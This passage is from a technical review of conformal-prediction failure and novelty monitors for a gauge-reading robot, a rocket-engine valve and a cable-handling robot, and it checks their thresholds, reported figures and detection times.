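| 95% | 41 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 49 |

At the 90% and 95% quantiles, the monitor labelled none of the 53 novel runs a success. With so few runs, the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 7%.

The failure model limits the detection of novel runs here, since every novel run that it rejected at these two quantiles also failed the success threshold. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is because the failure model was trained on several kinds of failure, while successes all look much the same. A model trained on a more varied class will probably reject fewer inputs.

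For the known classes, the paper gives only the number of correct labels. At the 90% quantile, 3 of the 37 known failures did not get the right label, but they may have been labelled successes, labelled novel or left without a label. The rate of missed failures, meaning failures labelled as successes, is therefore between 0 and 8% on the test set. An engineer would want to know the exact count, because each missed failure puts a wrong pressure in the log as a correct one.

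### Why accuracy collapses at the 100% quantile

The 100% quantile is presumably the highest calibration score. At that setting, all 53 novel runs fell within the success threshold, so at least one calibration success must have scored as high as the highest-scoring novel run. At the 95% quantile, which leaves only two or three calibration successes above the threshold, the success model rejected 46 of the 53. The monitor's ability to catch novel runs therefore depends heavily on a few unusual calibration successes.

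Correctly labelled successes fell from 41 to 34 to 4 as the quantile rose, although Ho and colleagues write that higher quantiles raise accuracy on the known classes and lower it on novel runs. Their claim is true of a single threshold, because raising it lets more genuine members of the class pass. With two thresholds, a successful run must pass the success threshold and fail the failure threshold to be labelled correctly. A higher quantile raises both thresholds, which makes the second condition harder to meet.

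At the 95% quantile, we expect about 42 of the 45 successes to pass the success threshold. Only 34 got the right label, so about 8 probably passed the failure threshold too. At the 100% quantile, most runs of every class probably passed both thresholds.

The published rule has no label for a run that passes both thresholds. Such a run also has no detection time, which the rule defines as the first moment a threshold rejects the run. If an engineer treats "nothing detected" as success, all 49 novel runs in the last row would count as successful readings. If the robot instead takes a second look whenever nothing is detected, it would do so for almost every gauge.

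Ho and colleagues call the 100% quantile "overly conservative" and prefer 90%. The two passages on false positives and false negatives that seemed to conflict earlier both support this choice. In the calibration passage, a "false negative" is a genuine member of a class that fails that class's threshold, so "positive" means accepted. In the results passage, "positive" more naturally means an alarm. On this reading, Ho and colleagues prefer an unnecessary alarm to a missed failure in both passages.

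### What the corrected rank would change

The collapse also affects what the system can guarantee at a 5% error level. With 37 known failures, the corrected rank is ⌈38 × 0.95⌉ = 37, so the failure threshold has to be the highest calibration score. If that is what the paper means by the 100% quantile, its table shows that the failure model rejects only 4 of 53 novel runs (7.55%) at that threshold, compared with 41 (77.36%) at the reported 95% quantile.

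The monitor labels a run novel only if the run fails both thresholds. With the corrected failure threshold, it could therefore label at most 4 of the 53 novel runs as novel, whatever the success threshold. The 41 detections at the reported 95% come from a failure threshold that is slightly too low for the guarantee.

The correction matters less at the 90% quantile, where it raises the ranks from about 41 to 42 for successes and from about 34 to 35 for known failures. The paper doesn't report accuracy at those thresholds, but they are below the highest scores, which cause the collapse.

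An engineer who wants 95% coverage with this score would have to collect more failures so that the threshold can fall below the few strangest ones. With 100 known failures, the corrected rank would be 96, leaving four failures above the threshold.

### Mahalanobis distance and two weaker scores

The table gives counts where the paper's percentages correspond to whole numbers of test runs. It keeps the percentage where they don't.

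| Score | Quantile | Successes correct (of 45) | Known failures correct (of 37) | Novel runs correct (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 90% | 90.00% | 90.00% | 53 |
| | 95% | 95.00% | 95.00% | 53 |
| | 100% | 45 | 37 | 53 |
| Latent distance (L2) | 90% | 18 | 30 | 29 |
| | 95% | 8 | 27 | 20 |
| | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 90% | 18 | 18 | 26 |
| | 95% | 17 | 7 | 19 |
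| | 100% | 0 | 16.98% | 9 |

Ho and colleagues distrust Mahalanobis distance because it tends to overfit the calibration set, even though it classifies every run of every class correctly at the 100% quantile. To compute it, they estimate how much the compressed frames vary in every direction. A grid of 32 × 18 positions has at least 576 directions, and a few dozen short videos contain little independent information about most of them. The estimated spread in some directions can therefore be close to zero, and a new success that differs slightly in one of those directions then gets a very large distance.

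This kind of overfitting also undermines the conformal guarantee. If the calibration examples are also used to fit the distribution, their scores come out too low, as they would if the engineer had calibrated on the training videos. The L2 distance carries the same risk because it is measured from the mean of the calibration set. An engineer can avoid the problem by computing the mean and spread from the training videos, which are not used to set the threshold.

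Ho and colleagues tried to make the Mahalanobis distance more stable by regularising the estimate and reducing the number of dimensions, but both changes also removed much of the difference between known and novel runs.

Reconstruction error was weak for a different reason, which is that the Cosmos tokenizer can reproduce almost any picture well, even one where the needle is hidden, so strange pictures don't produce much larger errors. At the 90% quantile, the confidence intervals for reconstruction error are 27–55% for successes, 33–64% for known failures and 36–62% for novel runs, all well below those for latent prediction error. The L2 distance did better on known failures (66–91%) but no better on successes.

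A further experiment shrank the frames to 256 × 144 pixels, a quarter as many as before. Ho and colleagues report that stronger compression improved classification by reconstruction error, but the gain is small and uneven. At the 90% quantile, this method classified one more success and one more known failure correctly, but two fewer novel runs. Latent prediction error still classified 41 successes and 34 known failures correctly, and its correct novel runs rose from 48 to 50. The monitor apparently doesn't need fine detail to separate these classes.

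### Numbers that do not add up

Ho and colleagues give a total of 290 videos, but the sets that they list add up to 257:

(14 + 14) + (6 + 6) + (45 + 37) + (45 + 37 + 53) = 257.

The paper doesn't account for the other 33.

Some accuracies are also impossible for the stated test sets. An accuracy of 90.00% would mean 40.5 of 45 successes or 33.3 of 37 known failures. The Mahalanobis accuracies of 90%, 95% and 100% would fit a set of 20 runs, but the paper lists no test set of that size. At the 100% quantile, reconstruction error has an accuracy of 16.98% on known failures, which matches 9 of 53 runs but no whole number out of 37. Training loss has an accuracy of 7.55% on successes, which matches 4 of 53. Perhaps someone divided by 53, the number of novel runs, or copied a figure into the wrong column. These entries don't affect the results for latent prediction error, whose percentages all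 match whole numbers of runs.

It matters more whether the calibration and test videos are different. Ho and colleagues write that they score "new videos" at test time, which implies that they are different. But the calibration and test videos each include 45 successes and 37 known failures, and the paper doesn't state that no video is in both sets. At the 90% quantile, latent prediction error got 41 successes and 34 known failures right. A plain 90% quantile would accept the same numbers from the calibration videos. If the sets were separate and no accepted run was ambiguous, both numbers would match about 2% of the time.

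That is weak evidence, since a large table will contain some coincidences. One result suggests that the test failures were not the calibration failures. With the smaller frames, Mahalanobis distance labelled 100% of known failures correctly at the 90% quantile. If the two sets had been the same, about three failures would have exceeded the threshold calculated from them.

If the calibration and test sets did overlap, the chosen quantile would partly determine the accuracy on successes and known failures. The overlap would not affect the accuracy on novel runs, 48 of 53, because those runs were not used in calibration.

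### Detection times

Ho and colleagues also compared when a score first crossed a threshold with when a human observer could tell how the run would turn out. They used the 95% quantile for this comparison, although the 90% quantile gave the best accuracy. The table shows the mean lead over the observer in seconds, with standard errors. A negative value means the score crossed the threshold after the observer had noticed.

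| Type of run and threshold crossed | Latent prediction error | Mahalanobis distance | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, success threshold | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.4 | −1.9 ± 1.2 |
| Novel, failure threshold | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 6.0 ± 0.4 | −2.1 ± 1.1 |
| Success, failure threshold | 3.5 ± 0.5 | 9.0 ± 0.2 | −0.7 ± 1.6 |
| Known failure, success threshold | 3.4 ± 0.5 | 8.6 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 1.1 |

For latent prediction error, the text describes a lead of 1 to 3 seconds, but the means in the table range from 1.8 to 3.5 seconds. All four means are several standard errors above zero, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Training loss was the only score slower than the observer on average, but its standard errors are so large that this may not be a real difference.

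The Mahalanobis times are another reason for distrust. A lead of 9 seconds in a 10-second video means successes cross the failure threshold almost as soon as the video starts, when the observer still can't tell how the run will end. The score may depend on the place or the recording session rather than the view of the gauge.

An alarm that comes before a human observer notices a failure may still come after the failure has begun, because people take time to notice a problem. Huang and colleagues measure from the onset of the failure instead. Their surgical monitor raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after onset for the failures it caught through a camera on the instrument's wrist.

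### Labelling at the first crossing

If a monitor has a single threshold, it can raise its alarm at the first crossing and get the same result as checking the maximum over the whole run, because the maximum is above the threshold exactly when the run crosses it at some point. With two thresholds, raising the alarm at the first crossing can change the result.

Ho and colleagues' formulas stop and label a run as soon as it crosses either threshold. Suppose glare drives the failure score above its threshold after 3.0 seconds and the success score above its own after 3.7 seconds. By the end of the video, the run has crossed both thresholds and is clearly novel. But the formulas label it a success at 3.0 seconds, when it has crossed only the failure threshold. If it had crossed the success threshold first, they would have labelled it a known failure. They label a run novel only if it crosses both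 thresholds at the same frame pair.

The detection times suggest that this would happen often. With latent prediction error, novel runs crossed the failure threshold an average of 0.7 seconds before the success threshold, and that order produces the label "success". The accuracy figures are probably unaffected, because Ho and colleagues summarise each run by its maximum scores before they classify it. A monitor programmed from the formulas as printed would be different and much worse.

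The remedy is to treat early labels as provisional, except for novel. A run that has crossed both thresholds stays novel, so the robot can act on that label at once. The label comes at the later of the two crossings, which is on average at most 1.8 seconds before the observer if both means cover the same runs. A success is final only at the end of the run, because the success score might still cross its threshold in the last second. The 3.5-second lead for successes shows only how early the monitor can rule out a known failure.

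"Known failure" is provisional too, because the failure score may still rise. But acting on it early does little harm here, since the robot only puts the gauge on a list for a later visit.

### What the authors concede about exchangeability

Ho and colleagues write that they cannot assume the conformal guarantees hold unless calibration and test data are perfectly exchangeable, and they present the quantile as a level they chose rather than as a guaranteed error rate. They expect changes in the environment, different operators and worn hardware to make old thresholds inaccurate unless someone recalibrates.

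For more detail they refer to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, which adds sensor drift to these causes.

All the videos come from one office and one industrial site and date from 9 July to 8 August 2025, so the test videos resemble the calibration data more closely than videos from a winter round or a third site would. Using one maximum per run deals with dependence between frames but not between runs. If an operator records the same gauge ten times in an afternoon, the videos share light, background and camera position, so they count as fewer than ten independent examples.

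Ho and colleagues propose using martingales to detect such shifts. A martingale here is a running total that tends to stay low while new scores look exchangeable with the old ones and grows when they don't. It could warn an engineer that the thresholds are out of date, but the system doesn't include one yet.

### The demonstration on Spot

The hardware test used the Spot robot and several gauges in an office. Ho and colleagues show example score traces for a successful run and a novel run, and the novel run's score crosses the threshold as expected. They don't report an error rate for the robot, so the test shows that the parts work together but not how often the labels are right.

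The robot responds to the three labels by waiting for the next command, returning to the gauge later or zooming in. Zooming in makes sense for a distant, blurry gauge, but it won't remove glare or a shadow. The paper describes no separate response for those problems, and no response for a reading that passes both thresholds.

A single classification took about three minutes. At that rate, classification alone would take 50 hours for the round of 1,000 readings in the earlier example. Almost all of the three minutes went on sending data over a network, because other users shared the robot and Ho and colleagues couldn't install their models on it. The scoring is nearly instantaneous. Ho and colleagues expect the full system to fit on the robot, since it needs at most about 1.5 GB of storage, including 1.3 GB for the Cosmos weights. Until it runs there, the delay cancels any lead of a few seconds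 over a human observer.

The demonstration may also have used the thresholds differently from the calibration. According to the paper, the camera captures two frames at runtime, and the system gives that pair one score. The thresholds come from the highest of many such scores over about 10 seconds. A single score is usually lower than a maximum, so successes would still pass the success threshold, but so would more known failures and novel pictures. The published traces cover about 10 seconds, so the robot may score more than two frames. If it doesn't, the engineer should calibrate on single frame pairs, one from each run.

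So far, the robot follows fixed rules when it responds. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Without Human Intervention in Uncertain Domains*, a summary of her doctoral research, Ho (2026) plans to connect the monitor to a planner that chooses how to recover from a specific failure. One option is for the robot to use the conformal scores to correct itself, by moving the camera in whichever direction makes the view look more like a success.

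## A rocket-valve monitor with a separate detector for novel signals

The gauge robot labels a picture novel when the picture fails both class thresholds. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille et al., 2025) describes a monitor that tests for novelty separately. It checks the electric motors that move a rocket engine's valves to control fuel flow. The researchers are from the French aerospace research centre ONERA and the rocket builder ArianeGroup. Engineers currently look for faults in European launchers only after the flight, in data radioed to the ground. Reusable launchers will need a monitor on board.

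### From sensor signals to three outputs

The simulated valve produces 14 signals, such as currents, voltages and positions, 1,000 times a second. The monitor reads them in 100-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, reduces the 1,400 numbers in each window to 16. Basora and colleagues trained it only on nominal (fault-free) runs, so its reconstructions should get worse when the valve malfunctions.

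The fault detector takes the 16 compressed numbers and gives a probability that the valve is faulty. If it raises an alarm, a second classifier takes the average reconstruction error of each signal and names one of three known faults. The novelty detector uses a single number, the mean absolute reconstruction error over the whole window.

Both classifiers learn from labelled faults because reconstruction error alone is a weak sign of a fault. A randomly chosen faulty window has a larger error than a randomly chosen nominal window only about 75% of the time. A fault detector trained on the compressed numbers ranks the faulty window higher 86% of the time.

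### Setting the novelty threshold

Only the novelty detector is conformal. Its calibration set contains 635,440 windows from 240 runs, 60 nominal and 60 with each known fault. With α = 0.01, the usual conformal rule sets the threshold at the 629,087th smallest reconstruction error, because ⌈635,441 × 0.99⌉ = 629,087. The monitor flags every window with a larger error. Basora and colleagues don't calculate p-values, but flagging windows with p ≤ 0.01 would give the same result.

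Nominal and faulty windows share this one threshold, so a "novel" window is one that is unusual compared with the known data as a whole. The threshold is meant to flag at most 1% of known windows on average, but that limit isn't guaranteed for any one class. The flagged calibration windows came mainly from two of the three faults. If one flagged window were enough to call a run novel, 9 of the 60 runs with the most severe fault would be called novel, and none of the runs from the other classes would be.

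Half of the calibration runs had already been used to decide when to stop training, and the other half to choose the settings, so the calibration errors may be slightly too low.

Basora and colleagues used inductive conformal anomaly detection, which Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman developed to find ships on unusual courses. The original version compares each new example with all earlier ones and recalculates every score. The inductive version, which is the split method described earlier, avoids this work (*From Actions to Understanding*, 2026). Laxhammar and Falkman found that its alarm rate on real ship tracks matched the chosen level (*Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*, 2015).

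### When the detectors disagree

The novelty detector never overrules the fault detector. It only adds a warning that the result may be unreliable.

| Fault detector | Novelty detector | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| no fault | known | normal |
| fault | known | a named fault |
| no fault | novel | normal, with a warning |
| fault | novel | a named fault, with a warning |

In the third row, a valve with an unknown fault may get both the label "normal" and a warning, and the operator has to decide which to believe. With two class thresholds, the valve would get the label "novel" instead.

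An earlier monitor for robot arms avoided the conflict by responding to both detectors in the same way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, combined a failure classifier with a novelty detector, and when either raised an alarm, the system called a person to watch the robot. The classifier learned from the moments just before people had intervened. The novelty detector measured how far a predicted future lay from clusters of past data. Liu and colleagues set its threshold at a percentile of past distances and loosened the threshold as the robot needed less help, so the detector had no fixed error level and no conformal guarantee.

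The evaluation compared the alarms with the moments when a person watching the robot chose to intervene. Across five tasks, agreement was 11–85% for the novelty detector alone, 39–87% for the failure classifier alone and 45–99% for both together. Two detectors will usually catch more interventions than one, but they may also raise more unnecessary alarms, and this comparison doesn't report those separately.

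### Calibrated probabilities are not conformal thresholds

Basora and colleagues also "calibrate" their fault detector, but in a different sense. A classifier has *calibrated probabilities* if, for example, 80% of the windows to which it gives a fault probability of 0.8 are faulty. Engineers calibrate a classifier by fitting a curve that converts its raw scores into observed shares of faults. Common choices are an S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) and any curve that never falls (isotonic regression).

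A calibrated probability measures how likely a fault is given this signal, which a conformal threshold does not. But that probability depends on how common faults are, unlike the bounds from class-conditional thresholds.

In the calibration set, 75% of windows are faulty. If the detector gives a window a 75% probability of being faulty, the signal is no evidence either way, because the probability would be 75% without the signal. If only 15% of windows were faulty, the same signal would give a fault probability of 15%.

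Something similar happened in the final test, where only about 15% of windows were faulty. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of faults rose from 4 to 44 percentage points. The gap closed again when Basora and colleagues removed the longest type of run, which restored the original mix.

They suggest raising the alarm limit on the probability from 0.75 to 0.83 for such a mix, using the formula r/(r + r′), where r and r′ are the two shares of faults, 0.75 and 0.15. The formula agrees with Bayes' rule only if r and r′ are odds instead, here 3 and 0.18, and the limit is then 0.94. They also doubt that anyone could estimate the share of faults in real flights.

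The pooled novelty threshold has a milder form of the same weakness. If the faults with large reconstruction errors became more common, the monitor would flag more than 1% of known windows as novel, even if the signals within each class had not changed.

### Adding up evidence over successive windows

A single window of 0.1 seconds can look faulty by chance. The monitor therefore uses a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), a running total of how far the fault probability exceeds a limit:

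Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − T − k), with C₀ = 0.

Here xᵢ is the fault probability in window i, T is the limit and k is an optional extra margin. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm. In the following example, which uses invented probabilities, T = 0.75, k = 0 and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.5.

| Window | Fault probability | Change | Running total |
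|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.95 | +0.20 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.95 | +0.20 | 0.65 |

The running total keeps the monitor from raising an alarm at the isolated spike in window 2. The spike's effect fades, and the alarm comes at window 7, after four high windows in a row.

Basora and colleagues use T = 0.75 and an alarm level of 4. They also print k = 2, which can't be right, because a probability never exceeds 1 and so the total would never rise above zero. Their results fit k = 0. With k = 0 and fault probabilities of about 0.98, the total passes 4 at the 18th window. At 10 milliseconds per step, that takes 0.18 seconds, which is the shortest detection time they report.

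### Does the guarantee for one window hold for a whole run?

The running total adds up calibrated probabilities, so it never had a conformal guarantee. The novelty detector does start from a conformal threshold, and it warns only after more than 100 flagged windows in a run. This rule is a plain count that never goes down, although Basora and colleagues describe it as based on CUSUM.

A false-alarm limit of 1% per window only weakly constrains such a count. The sizes of the datasets imply that the longest type of run has about 7,500 windows (75 seconds) and the two shorter types about 226 on average (a little over 2 seconds). If 1% of windows are false alarms, a long run contains 75 of them on average. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a count can far exceed its mean, the chance that a known long run triggers the warning is then at most 75/101, or 74%. For a short run, the limit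 is about 2%. The true rates could be far lower, but the threshold for single windows can't guarantee that.

Even the 1% is doubtful, because successive windows share 90% of their measurements and, as Basora and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee assumes independent samples. Their 635,440 windows come from 240 independent runs, and large errors cluster within runs. To avoid flagging any known run, they would have had to raise the limit from 100 windows to at least 2,107. No short run has that many windows, so at that limit the monitor could never have flagged one as novel.

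A simple repair is to score each run by its maximum, as the gauge robot already does. Laxhammar and Falkman do the same for ships in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), scoring a whole track by its most unusual section. For the valve, the engineer would take the largest reconstruction error in each of the 240 calibration runs. With α = 0.01, the rank is ⌈241 × 0.99⌉ = 239, so the threshold is the second-highest of these maximums. New runs would need the same mix of lengths and classes as the calibration runs.

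The same method would bound false fault alarms. The engineer would record the highest running total in each of the 60 nominal calibration runs and, for α = 0.05, use the 58th smallest as the alarm level. The dependence between windows wouldn't matter, but the 60 runs would have to be ones not used to tune the detector.

The count also delays the novelty warning. The 101st window ends 1.1 seconds into a run, while the fault alarm can come after about 0.2 seconds. An operator could therefore read the name of a known fault almost a second before learning that the signal is novel.

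### Results on simulated runs

All the data come from a numerical model with nine physical parameters. Basora and colleagues simulated ten faults. Nine put a single parameter out of range, and the tenth puts all nine out of range. They kept only abnormal inertia, abnormal load torque and the combined fault, because the others could not be told apart from normal operation. They tested on 240 runs during development and then on 900 runs they had set aside.

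| | Development test | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal runs with a false fault alarm | 2 of 60 (3%) | 19 of about 300 (6%) |
| Faulty runs missed | 31% | 34% |
| Accuracy in naming the fault | 92% | 94% |
| Known runs flagged as novel | 1% | 0% |

The paper lists the final set as 85% nominal, but that share must refer to windows rather than runs. There were 19 false alarms at a rate of 6%, so only about 300 runs were nominal, and the other 600 or so were faulty.

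Basora and colleagues attribute the doubling of the false-alarm rate to the different share of faults. That is unlikely, because the rate is calculated only from nominal runs and the thresholds didn't change. Chance is enough to explain the increase, since 2 false alarms in 60 runs give a 95% interval of 1–11% for the true rate.

Run length matters more, since 17 of the 19 false alarms came from the longest type of run. The final set has roughly 100 nominal runs of that type, so about one in six triggered a false alarm. Each additional window is another chance for the running total to reach 4, which is a problem for an engine that has to burn steadily for minutes. Raising T to 0.92 cut false alarms across both tests from 21 to 1 but increased the share of missed faults from about 30% to 40%.

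The monitor caught the vast majority of load-torque and combined faults, typically in about 0.2 seconds, but hardly any inertia faults, because they look so much like normal operation. For the final test, the spread of the reported detection times suggests that it caught about five of roughly 200 inertia faults, in which case inertia faults would account for nearly all of the misses. The overall detection rate was 66%. The monitor names a fault only after detecting it, so at most 66% of the faulty runs could have received the right name.

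The novelty detector caught all 27 novel runs, but the test was easy. Basora and colleagues made these runs by shifting every signal in training runs by a large constant, in some cases also flipping the signals or adding a slow drift. The resulting errors were so large that the choice of α made no difference. They warn that real novel signals may be closer to the known data and harder to catch.

The paper does not report a test on the seven faults it left out, which would have been harder. These faults could plausibly occur in a valve, and they would be novel to a monitor that had never seen them. But most of them overlap heavily with nominal runs, so the monitor would probably label many of them normal without a warning, as with the jammed gauge described earlier.

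It also contains no real engine data. The next step is a test bench with inexpensive electric motors that imitate the valve actuators.

### Comparison with one threshold per class

| Error | Valve monitor | One threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal run labelled faulty | no bound; 3–6% measured | at most α_S, together with nominal runs labelled novel |
| Known fault labelled normal | no bound; 31–34% measured | at most α_F, together with known faults labelled novel |
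| Known window flagged as novel | intended limit of 1% for all classes together | included in the two bounds above |
| Novel run accepted as known | no bound | no bound |

The valve monitor's guarantee is weakest for the most harmful error, labelling a faulty valve normal. The monitor also needs far more labelled failures than the method of Ho and colleagues, who used 57 known failures for training, validation and calibration together. Its training and calibration sets contain 720 faulty runs, which can be simulated but are too many for a launch programme to supply.

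Separate thresholds wouldn't enable the monitor to distinguish inertia faults from nominal runs. If the engineer calibrated a failure threshold on inertia faults at α_F = 0.10, the monitor could label at most 10% of them normal. But the signals overlap, so most inertia faults and many nominal runs would pass both thresholds and be labeled ambiguous. The operator would at least know that these runs could be either, whereas the existing design reports nearly all inertia faults as normal.

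Prediction sets can meet their coverage guarantee and still be of little use for diagnosis, as happened in a study of real vibration data. In *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five networks to recognise a normal bearing and three kinds of damage on one test rig, then tried them on another. Accuracy was between 24% and 36%, when guessing would give 25%. They then calibrated prediction sets on labelled examples from the second rig, and the sets contained the true condition at least as often as guaranteed. At α = 0.10, however, the average set held between 3.0 and 3.8 of the four possible labels, so on average it ruled out at most one condition.

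Mei and colleagues also claim that their method limits false alarms to the error level α, which doesn't follow. They calibrate all four conditions together, so the guarantee doesn't apply to normal bearings separately. They also call a bearing faulty whenever its set contains any fault label, even if the set also contains "normal". In the worst case, at an error level of 10%, the average set held 3.84 labels, so at most about 5% of sets could have had no fault label. If a quarter of the bearings were normal, the method must have called at least 79% of those normal bearings faulty.

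## A cable-handling robot calibrated on seven successful runs

The valve monitor used 720 simulated faulty runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* describes a monitor that needs no failed runs, either to train its model or to set its threshold. A technician more than 7,000 miles away controls the two-armed robot, which plugs in cables in a data centre. The robot's main failure is dropping the cable.

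The gauge robot's monitor was developed from this design, which has only a success threshold. The design labels each run either nominal or anomalous, so a dropped cable and a harmless oddity get the same label. Ward and colleagues used 83 successful runs for training and validation, which left 14 successes and 9 failures for calibration and testing.

### One number per run

The world model receives a short history of gripper-camera frames, joint positions and motor commands. Ward and colleagues take two scores from its predictions, the prediction error and the uncertainty, which is the average width of the predicted bell curves. Training on successes favours narrow curves that contain what happened next, so the curves should widen in unfamiliar situations.

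Both scores fluctuate from frame to frame, so Ward and colleagues smooth them over the latest 50 values, with the most weight on the newest. If the weights fall in equal steps, the newest value counts for about 4% of the average, so a single bad frame barely changes it. The highest smoothed value becomes the run's score.

One failure shows why the monitor has to use the maximum uncertainty over the run. The robot pulled at a cable that was already plugged in, then dropped it. The uncertainty rose quickly during the pulling but fell back to normal once the cable was out of view, so a check at the end of the run would have missed the failure. The uncertainty also rose during three abandoned attempts to grab a cable. These weren't failures, but grab attempts make up a small part of the training data.

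The runs last between 18 seconds and 3 minutes. Unless they are trimmed to equal length, as the gauge videos were, this monitor may tend to flag successful runs that are slow.

### What seven runs can promise

Ward and colleagues set the threshold on seven of the 14 spare successes, chosen at random, and tested it on the other seven and the nine failures. They repeated this 32 times with a target of 85%. For seven runs, the corrected rank is ⌈8 × 0.85⌉ = 7, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. Any target above 75% and up to 87.5% gives the same threshold, and a target of 90% gives an infinite one.

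A new success fails only if it is the strangest of the eight, so the expected acceptance is 7/8, or 87.5%. But seven test runs can easily give a very different figure. The chances follow from counting the ways to split 14 runs in half:

| Test successes rejected, out of 7 | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 or more | 10% |

The standard deviation of the acceptance rate is 16 percentage points, which includes random variation from both the calibration set (the Beta spread described earlier) and the test set. A single split could therefore have 57% or 100% acceptance even if nothing is wrong.

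### The measured results

The table gives percentages averaged over the 32 splits. The total weights the two classes by their 7 and 9 test runs.

| Score | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model uncertainty | 87.9 ± 17.0 | 95.1 ± 5.5 | 92.0 |
| World model prediction error | 88.3 ± 17.8 | 87.5 ± 12.3 | 87.9 |
| Flow model (logpZO) | 86.8 ± 20.4 | 91.3 ± 6.7 | 89.3 |
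| Autoencoder, distance to nearest success | 80.7 ± 20.3 | 55.2 ± 21.4 | 66.4 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 80.6 ± 20.5 | 45.8 ± 18.6 | 61.0 |
| Distance to cluster centres | 66.9 ± 33.7 | 34.4 ± 8.9 | 48.6 |
| Smoothness of movement | 64.7 ± 35.6 | 25.3 ± 18.1 | 42.6 |
| Random numbers | 55.3 ± 34.9 | 25.7 ± 20.5 | 38.7 |

The paper doesn't define the ± figures, but they are most likely standard deviations across splits. If the monitor caught all nine failures in 18 splits and eight in the other 14, the average would be 95.1% and the standard deviation 5.5 points, which matches the first row exactly. The same nine failures appear in every split, so the ± figures don't measure how well the monitor would do on other failures. Even catching all nine would be compatible with a true detection rate of 70%.

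The paper's abstract highlights a lead of 3.8 points over the next-best learned method, the flow model, which estimates how probable each compressed state is. That lead is a third of one failure per split. The world model's advantage in size is clearer, since it has about 570,000 trainable parameters and the competing methods have about 10 million.

For successes, 87.9 ± 17.0 is almost exactly what chance predicts. Ward and colleagues noticed that acceptance often missed 85% and inferred that the calibration and test runs may not come from the same distribution. They attributed this to the small number of runs, which can make the calibration half unrepresentative. The small number of runs is enough to explain the misses, because both halves come from one shuffled pool, so they are exchangeable by construction, and a spread of 16 points can occur without any difference in distribution.

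For the same reason, an average near 87.5% is no evidence that the threshold will keep working once the robot is in service. Shuffling the runs hides any change over time. A harder test would set the threshold on the earliest runs and try it on the latest.

### The quantile and the random score

The guarantee also depends on which score Ward and colleagues took as the 85% quantile. They mention no correction for a small calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the plain 85% quantile of n scores as the score at rank ⌈0.85n⌉, which for seven runs is the sixth. If Ward and colleagues used that score, expected acceptance would be 6/8, or 75%, and the stated limit of 15% on false alarms wouldn't hold. Software that interpolates between the sixth and seventh scores would give an expected acceptance between 75% and 87.5%.

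The three best rows are consistent with the corrected rank. Under that rank, an average over 32 splits should fall within about 3 points of 87.5% about two-thirds of the time, and all three rows are within that range. Under the plain quantile, they would be more than three standard errors too high. The two autoencoder rows, at about 81%, fall between the values expected under the two conventions.

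By the rank argument, the random score should accept about 85% of successes, like any other score, but the table reports 55.3%. Ward and colleagues attribute the low total for this row to the unequal class sizes and to the baseline's use of random scores rather than random labels. Neither explains the low success rate, since the share of successes accepted doesn't depend on how many failures are in the test. The varying length of the runs doesn't explain it either, because random splitting spreads long and short runs evenly between the halves.

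The spread is also too large. With seven calibration and seven test runs, no choice of rank gives a standard deviation above about 24 points, but three rows exceed 33.

The success percentages seem to come from a different calculation. All eight failure percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 288 (9 failures in each of 32 splits), but only two of the eight success percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 224 (7 successes in each of 32 splits). Some splits may have tested a different number of successes, or the averaging may have worked differently.

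One step described in the text, "averaging the resulting thresholds" from the 32 splits, departs from the rank rule. An average of thresholds depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so the theorem no longer covers it. Averaging would also mix the test runs into the calibration. But a single averaged threshold would make the results vary less between splits, so this step alone can't explain the random row. Until someone explains that row, the success column only weakly supports the claimed false-alarm limit, even where its numbers look right.

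### Larger numbers in simulation

Ward and colleagues also tested the method on Push-T, a simulated task in which a controller pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They trained on 1,028 successes and evaluated on 512 successes and 2,048 failures. They caused the failures by changing the blue block to orange or green, or by halving or removing its friction, with 512 runs for each change.

The uncertainty was generally higher for the altered runs, including those where only the friction had changed, than for the successes. The paper shows this in histograms with a 90% threshold and gives no detection rates. The simulation is large enough that chance in which runs are used for calibration matters little. With 256 calibration runs, for instance, the threshold's coverage would vary by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 11 with seven runs.

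All four changes are novel inputs in the three-way problem, so the test shows that the score reacts to unfamiliar colours and physics. But an orange cable that the robot plugs in correctly could trigger the same alarm as an orange block. Ward and colleagues accept that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, may cause false alarms.

### What changes in service

New lamps in the data centre would be one such change. They affect every frame of every run, so the maximum scores all shift together while the threshold stays the same. Suppose the scores of successful runs follow a bell curve and the threshold accepts 85% of them. If the lamps raise every score by one standard deviation, acceptance falls to 51%. If they lower every score by the same amount, acceptance rises to 98%, but the scores of runs with dropped cables would probably fall too, so more of those failures would pass.

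Wear has a similar effect, but gradually. As a gripper loosens, it moves a little differently each month for the same motor command, while the model still predicts how a new gripper would move. A new technician may combine familiar movements in an order that the training runs don't contain.

Using one score per run deals with correlated frames, but it does nothing about lamps, wear or technicians, which change the runs themselves.

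### Reweighting the calibration runs

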